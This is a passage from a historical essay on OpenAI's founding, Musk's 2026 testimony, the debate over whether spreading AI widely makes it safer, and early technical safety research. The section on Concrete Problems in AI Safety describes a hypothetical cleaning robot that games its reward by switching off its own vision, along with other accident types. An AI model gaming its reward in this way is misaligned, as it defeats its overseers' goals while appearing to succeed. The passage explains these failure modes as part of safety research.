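Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. He wanted the laboratory to build "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". They would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, California, and decide as they went along which work to make open source, meaning free for anyone to use and change.

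A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, a group of five would decide. For this group, Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This would have given the decision to five men who had made their money in technology, instead of to Google. That was arguably better than leaving it to one company with shareholders, but it was an odd start for a project meant to spread power to individuals.

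Altman proposed that the researchers' pay include shares in the start-ups that Y Combinator funded, so they could get rich without their wealth depending on what they built. A researcher who discovered that a system was dangerous could then say so without losing a fortune.

Altman and Musk had also been discussing an open letter on regulation. Altman suggested releasing it once the laboratory was under way, and he was happy to leave Musk's name off it. In March, Altman had treated regulation as the main response to the danger. Now he would be asking for it as one of the developers. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

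### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk gives a different account of OpenAI's origins. On 28 April 2026, the first day of his testimony against OpenAI, he told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). A speciesist, as the word is usually spelled, is someone who unfairly favours their own species.

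In Musk's account, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk called this insane, and Page replied with the insult. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source nonprofit".

Tegmark heard an argument of this kind himself. In *Life 3.0*, he also recalls Page calling Musk a "specieist" for treating some life forms as inferior "just because they were silicon-based rather than carbon-based". He writes that Page seemed outnumbered "that warm summer night by the pool" but defended his position eloquently. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, describe a similar scene by a pool after dinner. In their account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines and that many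 kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won.

So Musk's memory of the word is reliable, but in these two accounts Page sounds less callous than in the account given in court. He was arguing that it is wrong to count minds for less because they are made of different material. The argument is serious if machines can have lives of their own, which nobody knows. Even if they can, it does not follow that they may kill people, just as animals having rights would not mean that they may kill people.

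Sources disagree about the date of the conversation. Isaacson's *The control key* (2023) places a passionate debate between the two men at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Metz and colleagues date the insult to his 44th birthday party, also in Napa, in July 2015, and Musk testified that the conversation took place in 2015.

The later date is more likely. Metz and colleagues had two guests as sources, and Musk turned 44 in 2015. Tegmark's presence also fits the later date better, because his institute was giving out Musk's $10 million in July 2015 and did not exist in the summer of 2013. But there may well have been two quarrels, since Isaacson writes that Musk brought up the subject almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house. Musk had certainly turned against Page's control of AI by the end of 2013, when he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind.

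If the insult came in July 2015, it cannot be the reason OpenAI was founded, because Altman had proposed the laboratory in May and Musk had agreed to the plan in June. If it came in 2013, Musk waited two years to act on it, and did so only after Altman's proposal. The insult may still have made Musk more determined. He later called it "the last straw", and he gave the project far more of his attention in the months that followed.

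Musk had told a more believable version in 2023, tracing OpenAI to a series of late-night talks in which Page had not seemed to take AI safety seriously. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, quotes this version, along with Musk's claim that Page "felt betrayed" when Musk recruited Sutskever from Google. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him after that, although Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party.

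### From the dinner to the draft bylaws

A few weeks after the party, Musk and Altman had dinner with several AI researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Metz and colleagues write that this dinner led to OpenAI. The June emails suggest that the dinner's main purpose was to interest researchers in a plan that Altman and Musk had already agreed on.

Musk was still on DeepMind's ethics board when it met at SpaceX on 14 August, seven weeks after he had agreed to help build AGI before Google did.

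By 20 November the project had the working name YC AI, and Altman sent Musk its proposed legal structure. It would be a nonprofit registered in Delaware, with Altman, Musk and Sutskever on the board. The three would elect two outsiders by majority vote. This was a narrower group than the one in the June plan, which had also included Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz. Altman had written in June that whoever ran the research team probably should not help to govern it, but Sutskever was about to become research director.

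The proposal included a safety rule. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. This was an unusually concrete promise at the time, and the founders could have enforced it against their own staff. But it covered only releases, so it would not apply if a system escaped or caused harm inside the laboratory, the kind of accident Altman had described in March. The board would also have been policing itself, since three of its five members were founders.

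Musk did not mention the safety rule in his reply. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and he disliked combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator shares because it "muddies the alignment of incentives". Altman had meant to separate the researchers' wealth from their work, while Musk seems to have wanted the two more closely connected. Musk thought "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

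OpenAI (2024) published this exchange during the lawsuit to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. He did question it, but he also suggested keeping a nonprofit alongside the company and later accepted Altman's structure. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He had used almost the same phrase in a draft of OpenAI's announcement, 18 days after suggesting the C corp.

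### The billion dollars

Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 22 November. Brockman wanted to present the laboratory as "a neutral group" and to talk about humanity winning instead of any one company. Musk liked the draft but wanted it to appeal to the general public too, because he saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us".

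Musk also thought the $100 million the founders had been planning to announce was too small. He wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and proposed a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he wrote, and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

The founders chose the $1 billion figure for how it would sound, not because they had calculated that they needed that much. In the announcement, they wrote that they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. The figure was a reasonable way to reassure researchers who were thinking of leaving secure jobs, but it was easy to misread. On the day of the announcement, Higginbotham's *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (2015) described the $1 billion as "donated". In April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk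 about whether he had backed away from his promise to cover any shortfall, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

### What the founders announced

OpenAI (2015) published its announcement on Friday 11 December, the same week that AI researchers met in Montreal for NIPS, one of their main conferences. Brockman and Sutskever wrote it with the rest of the team. OpenAI's donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon's cloud-computing division, the Indian technology company Infosys and Y Combinator's research arm. Yoshua Bengio was one of five advisers.

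The founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society, or damage it "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers both loss of control and misuse. They wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They said they would encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world.

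Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening three days earlier. The sentence about who should have AI changed the most:

| Version | Key wording |
|---|---|
| Musk's draft, 8 December | AI spread "as broadly as possible", its power "not overly concentrated" |
| Altman's draft, 8 December | AI "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" |
| Announcement, in two copies from December 2015 | AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
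| Announcement on OpenAI's website, June 2026 | AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" |

Both drafts mentioned the concentration of power. The final text only implied it, through the word "evenly", which better suited Brockman's wish to seem neutral. The founders also did not name Google, although Altman's first email had been about beating it. They did not mention regulation or the planned rule on dangerous releases.

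Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the full text of OpenAI's announcement on the Future of Life Institute's website the day it came out, and that text included the word "safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted the same wording that month. The version on OpenAI's website in June 2026 does not include the word.

"Safely" was almost certainly in a version that OpenAI published in 2015, but it is unclear when or why the word disappeared. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), also dated 11 December, quotes the sentence without "safely", so OpenAI may have changed the wording within hours rather than years later, when it had more to sell. Or the Kurzweil writer may have quoted loosely, since the same quotation joins two phrases that appear in the opposite order in the announcement.

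In the phrase "as is possible safely", the word "safely" sets a limit on distribution that "as possible" would not. It was also the announcement's only explicit reference to safety, which an OpenAI co-founder had promised to make a "first-class requirement".

Higginbotham was glad that the laboratory existed but wanted it to include people from Washington and activists who thought that algorithms had already treated their communities unfairly. Her criticism also applies to the June plan, in which the founders wanted AI to serve everyone but proposed to put only people who worked in technology in charge of it.

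### Pay and DeepMind's counteroffers

The first offer letters, in November, gave researchers a salary of $175,000 and a 0.25 percent share in each group of start-ups that Y Combinator funded while they were there. Musk preferred a cash bonus that staff could exchange for shares.

On the morning of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day to try to kill it. He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering" researchers at NIPS, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries to $275,000 and asked each of them to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers.

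In February 2016, Brockman sent Musk a list of what other companies were paying or offering. It included these four researchers, the first two of whom were already at OpenAI:

| Researcher | Pay or offer elsewhere |
|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year from DeepMind, which he thought he could raise to $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year from Facebook, offered verbally |
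| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in shares |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year at Google |

Zaremba had turned down offers of several times his OpenAI salary, which is good evidence that he cared about something besides money. Schulman gave up little or no pay to join. OpenAI could also pay a great deal when it had to, and Thier reports that Sutskever was paid a salary of $1.9 million and a large starting bonus. Musk had written in his draft of the announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but the published version mentioned only that "the work is difficult".

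The list also gives reason to doubt Musk's 2023 claim that Google and DeepMind had about three-quarters of all AI talent before OpenAI was founded. Google was the strongest competitor, but Facebook was making some of the largest offers, and Apple was offering $550,000 in cash, although Brockman did not think anyone good was accepting.

### Why they did it

The announcement is poor evidence of the founders' motives, because they wrote it to hire people. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman on 8 December. Brockman had already said that looking neutral was the best way to become a leading research institution. The founders may have believed what they wrote, but they also had a practical reason to sound idealistic, since idealism was the one thing they could offer that Google could not easily match. "They unfortunately dont have 'do the right thing' on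 their side," Altman wrote of DeepMind, describing the mood among the new staff.

The best evidence that fear of unsafe AI was a motive comes from Altman, who published his blog posts before he had a laboratory to promote and put safety into both the June plan and the November bylaws. Musk's emails from 2015 contain nothing of his own about machines escaping human control. This does not mean he was unconcerned, because he had been warning the public since 2014 and had no need to persuade Altman. But the jury in 2026 had reason to question his concern. Musk testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about that. According to Axios, Savitt also implied during the cross-examination that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge.

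Fear of Google is much easier to find in Musk's emails. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote to Brockman on 22 February 2016, adding that if DeepMind won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". This was harsh, since DeepMind's founders had tried to limit Google's control over their work. Two months later, when a journalist asked him to respond to criticism from Mark Zuckerberg, Musk wrote that a powerful technology was "a double-edged sword". He wrote that it was wise to make sure no one company or person controlled AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

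The founders also wanted to win. In June 2015 Altman had described the mission as creating the first general AI, which they softened in the announcement to becoming "a leading research institution". On the afternoon of the launch, Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but that he liked the odds. On 19 February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, though he said it was better to overestimate a competitor than underestimate one. He wanted the staff to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people elsewhere would take notice.

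Musk's email shows how the argument from inevitability tends to work in practice. He thought a rival might be close, so he told his own laboratory to hurry, but he did not say what it should do if hurrying made its work less safe. Sutskever replied more calmly the same morning that nobody could build human-level AI yet because everyone, including DeepMind, still lacked key ideas.

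## Whether spreading AI widely would make it safer

When OpenAI's founders explained their laboratory to the public, they said AI would be safer if many people had it. Within a week, a critic replied that sharing it so freely could help destroy the human race. By early January 2016, Musk and Sutskever had privately agreed that OpenAI should share less as the technology became more powerful.

### The case for many AIs

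The journalist Steven Levy published an interview with Musk and Altman on the day OpenAI launched. *Should AI Be Open?*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015), quotes much of it. Musk described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and said, "We think probably many is good." Altman wanted everyone to have free access to AI, and did not want one entity to be "a million times more powerful than any human".

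Levy asked whether OpenAI's systems might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected them to, but said everyone would be able to use them, not just Google. Levy then asked whether this would also help "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated that question quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, and he expected many AIs to stop "the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He said that if there were only one extremely powerful AI, and it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it.

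Spreading AI widely was meant to address two fears, misuse and the concentration of power. The idea assumes that the AIs are about equally strong, that their owners can control them, and that good people can stop a bad person in time. Bystanders can often restrain a man with a knife, but however many there are, they can't do much about a man who has just released a deadly virus.

Brockman was more cautious in March 2016, when a fact-checker from *Wired* magazine sent him some questions. His draft answers, which Musk approved, are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check", but that he would not claim to have all the answers. Asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, he replied that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later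 be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately. Altman had told Levy that any work OpenAI did would be available to everyone, but Brockman promised only to give away the benefits of all the research, not all the research itself.

### Zuckerberg and the double-edged sword

In April 2016 the New York Times asked Musk to respond to recent remarks by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical". Zuckerberg praised a system that he said could diagnose skin cancer on a phone as accurately as the best dermatologist. He thought an AI disaster was much less likely than disasters caused by disease or violence. He said machines would always be subservient to people "unless we really mess something up". This was a large exception because Bostrom's book was about how easily people might make such a mistake.

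These remarks prompted Musk to call powerful technology "a double-edged sword". As evidence of the harm it could do, he pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which had gone online the month before and was posting racist messages within a day. He proposed approaching AI with caution and distributing its power widely, and gave this as his reason for founding OpenAI.

This is a fair answer to Zuckerberg, because a program that finds cancers is no evidence that other programs are harmless. But Musk's remedy does not follow from his premise. Giving everyone a double-edged technology gives them its harmful uses as well as its helpful ones. That makes people safer only if the helpful uses can block the harmful ones. Tay was also an awkward example for him, because it went wrong after Microsoft let anyone on Twitter talk to it.

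### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander had made the opposite complaint, that OpenAI's founders were not worried enough. His essay appeared on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute republished it. It begins with an invented history in which members of the elite in 1920 fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They pay for research into a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but that destroys the hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. They send instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

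Alexander criticized both sides of the interview for discussing who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". He wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to use one, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because someone would have had to solve the control problem first.

He preferred to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers all join her and give her a big lead. If she publishes her work as she goes, she loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download everything she has discovered, skip the tests and switch the system on.

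Alexander did not think this would happen in every case. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, many people will have AIs of similar strength, and it will matter a great deal who owns them. He agreed that OpenAI's plan made most sense in that world. It makes much less sense in a hard takeoff, when AI improves very quickly, because there may be very little time between the first useful AI and AIs that nobody controls.

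His evidence for a hard takeoff was mostly from evolution. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to early humans with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The comparison is weaker than it looks because human brains changed little between the late Stone Age and the atomic bomb. Most of the later advance came from people accumulating knowledge and passing it on, not from a jump in intelligence. His point about testing does not depend on the comparison. A program as clever as a cow has few ways to cause trouble, so its good behaviour would reveal little about how a much cleverer successor would behave.

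He also doubted that monopoly was as bad as the founders feared. People had once been terrified of Microsoft's hold over personal computers, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. Governments can also break up companies that grow too powerful. A company could avoid this only if its AI became stronger than the US military before anyone noticed. That would be a fast takeoff, in which he thought it was a mistake to give the research to everybody. He would also prefer Google taking over the world to human extinction.

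If the only two possibilities are monopoly and extinction, it is hard to argue against preferring monopoly. But Alexander relied on governments to restrain a monopolist and said little about a government holding the monopoly itself. His example was America's few years as the only nuclear power, when it bombed two cities and otherwise "mostly failed to press its advantage". A worse government, or one with a far more capable tool, might show less restraint.

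### Sutskever's private answer

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails wrote to Musk after seeing him and Altman praise open-source AI in interviews. The writer warned that open-source AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and might even increase the danger. They linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the essay to his colleagues within minutes, and Sutskever answered in less than an hour. He accurately summarised its argument that, if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with "overwhelming" amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this, and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they came nearer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should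 benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Three weeks after Altman told Levy that openness would help protect the world from Dr. Evil, Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told his colleagues that sharing everything in the short and perhaps medium term would help with recruitment. Researchers like to publish because other employers learn how good they are from their published work.

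In June 2015 Altman already planned to decide case by case what to open-source, and in January 2016 Brockman said publicly that everything except OpenAI's mission was a tactic. The founders had therefore not secretly abandoned a promise to publish everything. Altman's answers to Levy differed from these statements, but they were what most of the public heard.

### Bostrom on openness and the race

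Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) was the first long academic treatment of the question. Bostrom quotes Musk's remark to Levy that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" is to give it to as many people as possible. He thanks all three founders of DeepMind, which was OpenAI's main competitor, for comments or discussion.

Bostrom considered both the control problem and what he called the political problem of getting the people who control AI to use it for the common good. OpenAI's public case was mostly about the political problem. Bostrom agreed that openness would make it less likely that a small group could keep the benefits of AI for itself.

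His main objection was that sharing algorithms would leave more developers close to the front at the end of the race, because they would differ only in their computers and data. Suppose the leader has a working superintelligence but needs six more months to build and test the controls. With a two-year lead, it can wait. But if a dozen rivals are a month behind, waiting means losing the race, and at least one of them will probably go ahead without the controls. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can accept the slower speed.

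A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, applied this argument to OpenAI. It claimed that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been on its own, and that OpenAI's published results would help create other competitors that might care less about safety.

Bostrom was also unsure that openness would spread power in the way the founders hoped. In a footnote he describes a deliberately simple model. Suppose an AI requires k separate ideas, and each researcher comes up with any particular one at a rate of r per year. The chance that one person working alone finds all of them within y years is

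(1 − e^(−ry))^k

For a group of n researchers who share their ideas, rn replaces r. If ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members (illustrative figures), the group is about 7 times as likely as a lone researcher to find a single idea, but about 13,000 times as likely to find all five when five are needed. Large laboratories therefore have an enormous advantage when everyone keeps secrets. When everyone publishes and only one idea is missing, a small team has a real chance of finding it and might then gain control of the future on its own. If progress is limited by computers rather than ideas, openness favours whoever already owns the most computers.

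There were also arguments for spreading AI widely. Developers can measure a system's performance, but they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders who can inspect the system may therefore be especially useful for finding its dangers. If all the developers expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they also have less reason to hurry.

Bill Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander in March that year in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted overwhelming public opinion in favour of transparency and against secret, large-scale AI projects. He also asked how much computing the first human-level AI would require. If it needs a vast amount, a careless hobbyist who downloaded Dr. Good's plans could not build it, though a careless company or government might.

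Krakovna, one of the Future of Life Institute's founders, thought the fear of concentrated power was justified but noted that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom had also treated the parts differently, arguing that developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, but that whether to publish code and algorithms depended on timing. He thought early results would probably spread anyway, so a laboratory could publish at first and stop when its work became dangerous.

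This was almost exactly Sutskever's plan, and Bostrom identified its weakness. A laboratory that is open early on but can stop sharing whenever it likes might withhold its most powerful systems, which are the ones that matter for the concentration of power.

### A worked example

A small calculation makes the disagreement about misuse clearer. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose n people or organisations each have a powerful AI, and each has an independent probability p of using it for a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one attack is

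1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder has an independent 0.1 percent chance of using AI to attack, the chance of at least one attack is 0.3 percent with 3 holders and 63 percent with 1,000. Altman was right that most people are good, but with enough holders an attack is still likely.

He also expected the good AIs to stop the bad ones. If defenders stop 99 percent of attempts, each holder's chance of succeeding falls to 0.001 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent.

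| Holders | Chance that each one attempts misuse | Attempts stopped | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | none | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | none | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | none | 5% |

Good defences alone don't make spreading AI the safer choice, because they would also help if there were only three holders. The founders also needed to believe that a sole holder is especially likely to abuse its power or especially hard to stop. In the last row of the table, a sole holder has a 5 percent chance of abusing its AI, and nobody is strong enough to prevent it. Spreading the technology to 1,000 holders is then safer only if defenders stop more than about 95 percent of attempts.

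People who agree about human nature can still disagree about openness. Those who expect strong defences and fear monopolists will side with Altman, while those who expect attackers to have the advantage will side with Bostrom. Bostrom's example was a cheap engineered microbe that wrecks the natural environment and costs far too much to guard against.

Both numbers are hard to estimate. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, gives a reason not to underestimate the risk from a sole holder of AI. There were real Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance, but in both cases people later decided that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. A government or a "safety conscious" laboratory with sole control could also point to real dangers whenever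 it wanted more power.

The number of holders matters as well. Altman talked about making AI available to everyone rather than to 1,000 carefully chosen organisations. With a million holders, the same 0.1 percent would mean about 1,000 attempts. Defenders who stopped 99 percent of them would still let about ten through, and they would have to stop 99.999 percent to bring the risk back down to 1 percent.

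The model assumes that each holder behaves independently, but Bostrom pointed out that open development might lead many laboratories to build on the same code, so their AIs could share a flaw and fail together. The defenders' AIs might fail with them. The model also counts all misuse as equally bad, although a monopolist's abuse might last for generations while some attacks would be terrible but brief. And it leaves out the benefits of wide access, such as cheaper medicine.

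The formula's biggest omission is loss of control, which was Alexander's main concern. It counts only people who decide to do harm, so it leaves out Dr. Amoral, who intends none. An AI that nobody controls would not reliably help the defenders either. Bostrom pointed out that having many competing humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

### How OpenAI's release policy changed

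OpenAI officially moved away from openness in its Charter of April 2018, two months after the release of a report on the malicious use of AI that some of its staff had helped to write. OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to put more emphasis on sharing research on safety, policy and standards. Bostrom had recommended a similar approach two years before, and Sutskever had described one to Musk.

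OpenAI also promised in the Charter to avoid helping anyone "unduly concentrate power". If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But the Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and after working hard to stay in front, it would not find it easy to conclude that someone else should win.

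The first prominent test of the new policy came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it described the research in a paper but released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August. In November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers.

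Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August, before OpenAI had released the full model, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of it. The delay therefore gained only a few months, but they were useful because people could study the smaller versions and learn to detect machine-written text. The delay did not prevent misuse by anyone willing to wait or to repeat the work. The lack of evidence of misuse is hard to interpret, since a successful fake would have gone unnoticed.

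After GPT-2, OpenAI mostly kept its best language models on its own computers and let people use them over the internet. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not reveal the model's size, citing competition as well as safety. Sutskever told The Verge that year that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

The mention of competition is a reason for some suspicion, because a company will often keep the same secrets whether it wants to protect its profits or the public. Musk complained in his 2024 lawsuit that OpenAI had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied by publishing Sutskever's email, which supports its claim that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI".

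OpenAI also argued that it was spreading AI by offering a free version of its product, which hundreds of millions of people used. In 2015, neither Altman nor Alexander had paid much attention to the possibility that a company would let the public use a model but keep it on its own computers. Under this arrangement, the public gets many of the benefits, and the company can watch for misuse and cut off offenders, which it can't do once people have downloaded a copy. But the company can also cut off anyone else, so the arrangement does almost nothing about the concentration of power.

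OpenAI partly returned to openness in August 2025, when it released two models called gpt-oss. Anyone could download and modify their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how, before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could by training it further on biology and hacking. It was still less capable in those areas than one of OpenAI's closed models, and it added little to what people could do with other open models.

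This was a better test than waiting to see whether anyone misused the model, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. But it also meant that OpenAI gave away only models it had judged not to be very dangerous and kept its strongest ones, although Altman had promised in 2015 to share the superhuman AI itself.

OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026. A comparison on the website index.vn found them vaguer than the Charter, with fewer commitments by OpenAI and more suggestions for the whole industry.

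In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. It began releasing the model widely, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

There is a good case for this decision. If the testers can use Astra to find and fix weaknesses in important software before others have a system as strong, defenders will stop a larger share of attacks before the number of possible attackers grows. The benefit may not last long, since competitors may soon build similar systems and someone may release one openly. In the meantime, OpenAI decides who is in the small group, although Altman told Levy in 2015 that everyone should be able to use such systems,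 instead of "just Google".

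## The technical safety research of 2016 to 2018

While OpenAI's founders were deciding how much to share, researchers at OpenAI, Google and several universities turned the fears of 2014 into problems that other scientists could work on. Between June 2016 and February 2018 they published three influential papers, covering accidents, training AI with human feedback, and misuse. Dario Amodei co-wrote all three, the first while at Google and the other two after moving to OpenAI.

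### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Russell's vacuum cleaner example had already shown how a machine could follow its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used an office-cleaning robot to sort such failures into types. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, all at Google Brain, wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants had supported Christiano and Steinhardt.

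They called the failures accidents, meaning that a designer had one task in mind and the system did something harmful and unexpected instead.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision, because its reward depends on not seeing any mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a mobile phone like a sweet wrapper, because people can't check every item |
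| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor with habits that were safe only in an office |

Side effects and reward hacking happen when the designer specifies the wrong goal. Oversight is a problem when people know what they want but find it impractical to check the system often enough. In the last two rows, the goal may be right, but the robot does damage while it is learning, or what it has learned stops being true when its surroundings change.

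The obvious ways to stop the robot from breaking things have flaws. If a designer penalised every difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot would have a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box could cause harm.

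Penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings doesn't quite work either. One standard measure of influence depends on how many outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. A robot with this penalty might also smash a vase to lose the option of smashing it later.

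Readers of Bostrom would have recognised much of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), but Amodei and colleagues left superintelligence out of their argument. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They proposed experiments that people could start at once, such as building a speech recogniser that can flag when its transcription may be wrong. They described the work of Yudkowsky's institute as more philosophical, and said it had not focused much on modern machine learning.

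*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made the subject respectable, which the open letter alone could not do. A graduate student could now work on reward hacking and publish the results at an ordinary conference without taking a position on whether AI threatened human survival. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called it a "landmark paper" and organised its discussion of AI safety around the same five problems.

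The cleaning robot example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives only weak support for worrying about anything much worse than a broken vase. Amodei and colleagues admitted that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge". A reader could accept that all five problems were real and still agree with Etzioni that superintelligence was far away.

### Training a robot by comparison

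Christiano next worked on oversight. By June 2017 he had joined OpenAI, and he and Amodei wrote a paper with several people from DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg. Given how much Musk feared DeepMind, the collaboration suggests that the researchers got on better than their funders did.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train machines to do things that people can recognise but can't easily describe. For example, nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for a well-scrambled egg. Russell's approach of learning from what people do doesn't help much if the robot's body is so unlike a human's that nobody can demonstrate the task. And a person can't score every action, because the machine may need thousands of hours of practice.

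Their solution was to train a second neural network to imitate the person's judgment. It works like this:

1. A program controls a simulated robot or plays a video game, badly at first.
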